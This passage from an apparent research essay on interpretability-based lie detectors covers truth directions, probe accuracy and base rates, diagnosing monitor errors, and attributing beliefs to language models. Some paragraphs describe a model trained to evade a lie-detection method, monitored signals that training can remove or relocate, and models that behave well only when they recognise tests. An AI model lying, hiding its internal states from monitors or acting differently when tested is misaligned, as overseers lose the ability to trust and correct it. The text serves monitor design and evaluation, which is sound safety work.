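Even if a feature is about something, it may not track that thing reliably. On teleosemantic theories, a state whose function is to track truth can fail often, as in Papineau's example of eagle calls that are mostly false alarms. So a company that somehow learned that a feature was about lies would still have to measure how many lies the feature missed.

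The better reason for a company to care about these theories is that they address why a state tracks what it does. A good test score shows that a correlation held on the test data. Knowing what produced the correlation gives some reason to expect it to hold elsewhere, and suggests where it won't. Anyone who knows how a smoke alarm works can predict that it will work in a new house and that it won't detect carbon monoxide.

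In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one such explanation for truth directions. In their training data, true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. A model that can tell which kind it is reading can better predict what comes next. Their one-layer model first memorised individual facts and only later separated true statements from false ones along a direction, which improved its predictions. They found supporting evidence in ordinary pre-trained models.

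If a truth direction in a commercial model developed this way, it exists because it helped predict whether more true statements would follow. In an encyclopaedia, that is nearly the same as tracking truth. In a conspiracy theorist's monologue, false statements are likely to follow even a true one, so the most useful state might track the kind of speaker and hardly distinguish the speaker's true sentences from the false ones. That would fit the difficulty von Klinski and colleagues' probes had with true and false answers from the same character. This explanation is speculative, since their study didn't test it, but it shows how a company could use a state's history to anticipate a failure.

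Developers can train a model in ways that change what a monitor detects. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to evade the paper's own method for reading knowledge that a model won't reveal, and recommends pairing that method with other checks. If a monitor reads a state that the model doesn't use, training can remove the signal without harming the model's other abilities. But if the model needs the state to lie convincingly, removing it should make its lies less convincing. This gives the monitor some protection, but not much, because the model might store the same information in a form the monitor doesn't read.

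Some safety claims would depend directly on what a feature is about. Suppose a developer finds a feature that is active when a model is being tested, and wants to know whether the model behaves well only because it recognises the tests. The model misbehaves in 2% of test scenarios, and this figure doesn't change when the developer switches the feature off. That is reassuring if the feature was the model's only way of recognising a test. But if the feature only tracked artificial-sounding prompts, the model may still have recognised the tests in some other way, and the result shows very little about why it behaved well.

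If the figure instead rises to 8%, the feature affects behaviour, and the original 2% may understate how often the model will misbehave in ordinary use. The developer would still need to switch off other features of similar strength for comparison, because switching off a feature might damage the model and make it misbehave more often, whatever the feature was about.

### Prediction, diagnosis and belief

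A company that only wants to flag answers for human review needs an internal state that predicts lies well enough for that purpose. Cooney and colleagues call this the weak hope for lie detectors. A detector could fulfil it by tracking something that correlates with lying, such as general misbehaviour, as long as auditors also use other tools.

A good accuracy figure is not enough to justify trusting a monitor. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a probe caught at least 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found a problem in how the released code set the threshold, and when they corrected it, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%. Suppose the corrected probe monitors 100,000 answers, of which 100 are lies. It catches about 73 lies but also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest answers, so only about one alarm in 15 is a real lie. That may be acceptable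 if a person checks each alarm, but not if every alarm shuts down a customer's account. Whoever runs the monitor can work this out without knowing what the model's internal state is about, but they need to know how common lies are and whether the error rates hold in their own setting.

To diagnose an error, we need a standard for what the state is supposed to do. Suppose a monitor fails to flag the sentence "Paris is not in France". If the state it reads is supposed to track close association, it is working properly and the company needs a different probe. If the state is supposed to track truth, the fault is in the model, and a new probe would only hide it. On Williams's account of deployment functions, the company's purpose can supply the standard, so it need not come from the model.

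The company would also have to check that the state affected the answer. According to Beckmann and Queloz's *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), language models have sophisticated mechanisms alongside shallow rules of thumb. A model could have an accurate internal record of where Paris is and still produce the wrong sentence through a different mechanism. That wouldn't necessarily mean the model was lying.

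Attributing a belief requires the most evidence. Cooney and colleagues describe a "strong hope" that detectors could support claims such as being 95% sure that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. Researchers would need to show that the state meets standards like Herrmann and Levinstein's, that it is a belief rather than an acceptance or part of a role, and that it is about the goal rather than something that usually goes with it. Existing detectors are far from this. On the model GLM 5.1, the best single-layer detector reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91, and that was on prompted lies.

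The strong hope may still be worth pursuing, because beliefs and goals help to predict behaviour in untested situations. A single dangerous action could be a mistake that the model is unlikely to repeat. As Cooney and colleagues argue, evidence that the model also had a harmful goal would be a stronger reason to expect it to try again.
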